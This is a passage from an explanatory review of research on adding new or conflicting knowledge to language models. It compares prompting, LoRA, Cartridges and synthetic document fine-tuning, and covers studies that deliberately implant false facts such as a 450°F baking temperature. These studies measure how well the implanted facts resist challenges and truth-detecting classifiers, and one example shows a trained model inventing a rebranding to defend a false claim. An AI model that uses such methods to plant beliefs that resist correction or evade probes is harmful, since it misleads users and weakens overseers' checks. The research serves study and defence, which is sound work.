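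Eyuboglu and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. In their tests on Llama, larger LoRA updates lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 54.7% to 45.3%, while larger Cartridges lowered it only to 54.3%. The two studies used different models, settings and tests, so we can't yet say that either form of storage is generally safer.

Results on Gemma-3-12B also weaken the case for Cartridges. With the right document, the prompt averaged 68.9, compaction 65.2, LoRA 50.8 and Cartridges 37.3. Cartridges also cut the model's score on school mathematics from 88.7 to 36.1, with large differences between runs, so they damaged the model as well as failing to convey the documents. Whether LoRA or Cartridges scores higher depends on the model, but both trailed the prompt on both models. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest starting a Cartridge's training from a compacted cache, which may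 avoid some of the forgetting.

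## New information that conflicts with what the model already knows

Unlike the Barrington sentence, a correction contradicts something the model learned in pretraining. If a company has a new director, the old director's name may still be in the model's weights. A model that names the new director when asked directly may still use the old name in a distantly related task or after a user objects.

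Fine-tuning can do better than prompting on this kind of test. Models often act on a statement in the prompt, even a false one, but they tend to abandon it when challenged. Models trained on thousands of documents that treat the statement as true usually keep to it. But this training also has side effects that prompting doesn't, including more false answers about unrelated facts.

### Whether models follow the prompt

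Experimental results differ on how often a model follows a passage that contradicts its stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name, and models still gave the original answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported a different answer, and models followed them 96% of the time.

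Simply swapping one name for another can produce a passage that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still mentions the Seine, which gives a model good reason to doubt it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) also attributes models' earlier tendency to stick to what they had learned to crude substitutions. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, warns that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned, but this seems to depend heavily on how convincing the text is.

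Models can also make mistakes by following the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when it was also given highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent models fall back on stored facts when they reason about a passage. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles, such as the one on the Apollo programme, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones that kept the text consistent. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, answered the same questions about both versions.

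When the answer depended on the replaced details, accuracy on reasoning questions fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points in every model. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers repeated the real-world fact, so the models rarely overrode the passage with a stored answer. They reasoned less well about unfamiliar things, much as Gemini struggled with long prompts full of nonsense words. Conflict itself seems to reduce accuracy too, since accuracy was lowest when about half of the details were real and half invented.

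### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false facts on purpose, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They define belief depth as the degree to which such a fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining, and measure it in three ways:

| Measure | What the experimenters do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Set tasks in which the fact matters but the question doesn't state it | Write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget |
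| Robustness | Tell the model to scrutinise its beliefs, ask it to find errors in a text, or have another model argue against it | Claude 4 Sonnet argues over four turns that 450°F is wrong |
| Internal representation | Train a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones by the model's vectors | The classifier labels the statement about 450°F as true |

They tested 24 false facts on Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were events from after the model's training cutoff, which it had no reason to doubt. Others were false versions of earlier events, subtle technical errors, or claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then tried three ways of getting the model to adopt it:

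- *Prompting.* Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and the researchers used the most convincing one.
- *Direct weight editing.* A method called AlphaEdit calculated a change to the weights that links a subject to a new answer, such as cake baking to 450°F.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).* A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The researchers then used LoRA to train Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

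The documents for one fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate.

### What survived a challenge

Prompting and SDF both did well on generality. Both models used the false fact in practical tasks and in reasoning about its consequences, except with the most implausible facts. Both also answered in line with it when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Direct editing did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of a fact without the rest.

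The difference between prompting and SDF appeared when the researchers challenged the model's belief. When they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, belief in the false fact fell substantially in the prompted model but only slightly in the SDF model. In the debates, the prompted model often gave up the false fact, while the SDF model often defended it with details from its training documents.

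Longer reasoning didn't help models recover the truth either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. More thinking did not consistently weaken its belief in them, and in at most 10% of cases it switched between the false claim and the true one while reasoning.

The ordinary classifier labelled most of the false facts as true after either prompting or SDF. A stricter one, trained on Llama 3.1 8B to catch implanted falsehoods, detected most of them. It failed on the most plausible SDF facts, which were all the events after the cutoff and three of the five earlier ones. A classifier can pick up on differences unrelated to truth, so its success doesn't prove that the model represented the other facts as false.

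Variety in the training text mattered for the same reason as in earlier experiments. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones.

### Facts that are too implausible

SDF worked less well on facts that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted success well, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

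Labelling the documents as false made little difference. Slocum and colleagues began each one with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. When they put such a document in the prompt and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily detected the warning. Yet training on the labelled documents implanted the more plausible claims about as well as training on unlabelled ones. The warning weakened belief only in the most implausible claims.

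This is a serious disadvantage of training when documents contain errors, since a correction at the top of a page may not stop the model from learning the false claims below it. However, training failed to implant the facts when the examples were conversations in which the model was told to pretend they were true, presumably because it learned to play a role instead.

### Training a model to adopt what is in its prompt

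SDF needs a separate training run for each new set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model just once to treat any fact in a marked field of its system prompt as its own knowledge. For each of many false facts, they put the fact in the field, followed it with a document that assumes the fact, and trained the model to predict the document. They then tested the model on facts it hadn't seen.

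Contextual shadowing, which Park and colleagues described, is useful here because the training is meant to teach the model to treat the field's contents as true rather than to store each fact in its weights. At the learning rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, the model was no more likely to accept a training fact when the field was empty than it had been before training.

On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about ten percentage points. Adding more documents about the same facts helped much less. With 40 training facts, going from one document per fact to 500 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32 on a separate set of questions.

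The belief rate is supposed to count only answers that use the fact without citing the prompt as its source. The headline figures may also include answers that cite the prompt, because an appendix separately reports rates that exclude them, about 0.54 with 100 facts and 0.76 with 4,000. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 to 0.6 over the same range.

Sutradhar and Roger also challenged the model twice, first by asking whether it was sure and then by telling it that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original Qwen3-8B still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for using the fact without mentioning the prompt raised the trained model's rate to 55%. In the main comparison, models trained on a single fact still resisted challenges better.

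Rewarding a model for not mentioning its source could teach it to keep quiet without making it any more convinced. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into the words they make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten words at each middle layer, just after the model had read the fact:

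| Model | False fact in the field | True fact in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained to adopt the field's contents | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The trained model therefore seems not to have registered the false facts as false. But its count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt also fell, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the training may have made it less sceptical of system prompts in general.

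### When naming the source is the right answer

In one test, the original Qwen3-8B accepted a false fact in its prompt 30% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt only 8% of the time. The belief measure counts answers that cite the prompt as failures, so about three quarters of the answers that accepted the fact failed. Someone using RAG might want those answers, because "according to the supplied manual" shows where the claim comes from and how to check it.

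The trained models could do the opposite. A version of OLMo-2-7B was trained on the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a question mentioned Apple's own account of beginning in Cupertino in 1976, the model still answered Seattle and attributed the confusion to a made-up rebranding in 2006. This counts as a success on a measure of belief depth, but it is a bad answer by almost any other standard.

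Not every model learned to present the facts as its own. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on new facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. It scored poorly on belief even though the prompt strongly influenced its answers.

The challenges in Slocum and colleagues' tests favour training in a similar way. One instruction tells the model to answer according to what it actually believes, "not what you were taught", which a prompted model can do because the original fact is still in its weights. A model should also abandon a false statement when it is given a good argument against it. Holding on to new information is useful when the information is true and the objection is mistaken, as when a customer misremembers a company's current policy. The tests used only false facts, so they measure how firmly a model keeps to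 a claim but not whether it can tell a good objection from a bad one.

Prompting also used far less text than SDF, a single system prompt compared with 20 million tokens of documents. Prompting still did worse than SDF when the prompt included 20 example conversations, eight of which treated the false fact as true. A test that matched the amount of data would have to put far more of the documents in the prompt.

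### More false answers about other facts

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it give wrong answers to questions it could answer before. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on mixtures of known and new facts. The model was slower to learn the new facts, and it gave more false answers as it learned them. Stopping training early prevented most of these added errors, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

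Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before this training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when they trained the model only on known facts, so the cause was the new information rather than fine-tuning itself.

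The damage depends on how similar the new names are to familiar ones. The researchers taught the model 10,000 made-up facts about which country a place is in, using four kinds of place name:

| Place names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities in the model's vectors | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
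| City-like names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like names, such as "Bergadena" | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the loss reached 39 points for city-like names but stayed between 0 and 4 for random identifiers. If the weights had run out of capacity, performance would have suffered in both cases.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the weights as a store that links a vector for each name to a direction for its answer. If a training step teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece, it changes the score of any answer $y$ for Milan by

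$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\,k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the direction for answer $y$, $\bar u$ is the average direction of the model's current predictions, and each $k$ is the vector for a name. The last factor is large if the two names have similar vectors, so the update also pushes Milan towards Greece. A random identifier overlaps much less with Milan and has little effect on it.

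Their remedy uses KL divergence to penalise the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This is a form of distillation, but the teacher, the earlier copy, has no document in its prompt and serves only to preserve what the model knew. The penalty cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. LoRA did not solve the problem in this test, although it had protected Qwen3-8B's general abilities when researchers used it to store documents.

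Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found the greatest harm when every training example of one kind of fact was new to the model. For example, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B what some unfamiliar people had studied, but included no such facts about familiar people. Across the four kinds of fact they tested, accuracy on known facts of the same kind fell by more than half. The model now paid less attention to the name in the question and more to the words around it. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training largely restored its attention to names and reduced the errors.

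Changes to the attention weights can't fully explain the loss, because Kaplan and colleagues saw the same loss when they froze those weights and trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. But attention compares vectors that the feed-forward layers help produce, so it can shift even when its own weights stay the same. The two accounts may therefore describe the same damage at different points in the model.

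### Invented things that start to seem real

SDF can also blur the line between real and invented things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, was real or fictional, along with 24 real things of the same types. They compared the probability of "real" with that of "fictional" as the next word:

| Model | Probability of "real" for real things | Probability of "real" for invented things |
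|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 |
| SDF on one false fact, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Trained to adopt facts in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 |

Training on a single false fact made the models far more likely to accept unrelated invented things as real. Thousands of documents that confidently describe something untrue may teach a model to expect unfamiliar names to be real. Training on many facts did less harm, perhaps because each false fact appeared in the prompt and the training data also included true facts and ordinary instructions. Famous fiction was much less affected, and the single-fact models gave places and companies such as Hogwarts and the Tyrell Corporation an average probability of 0.063 of being real.
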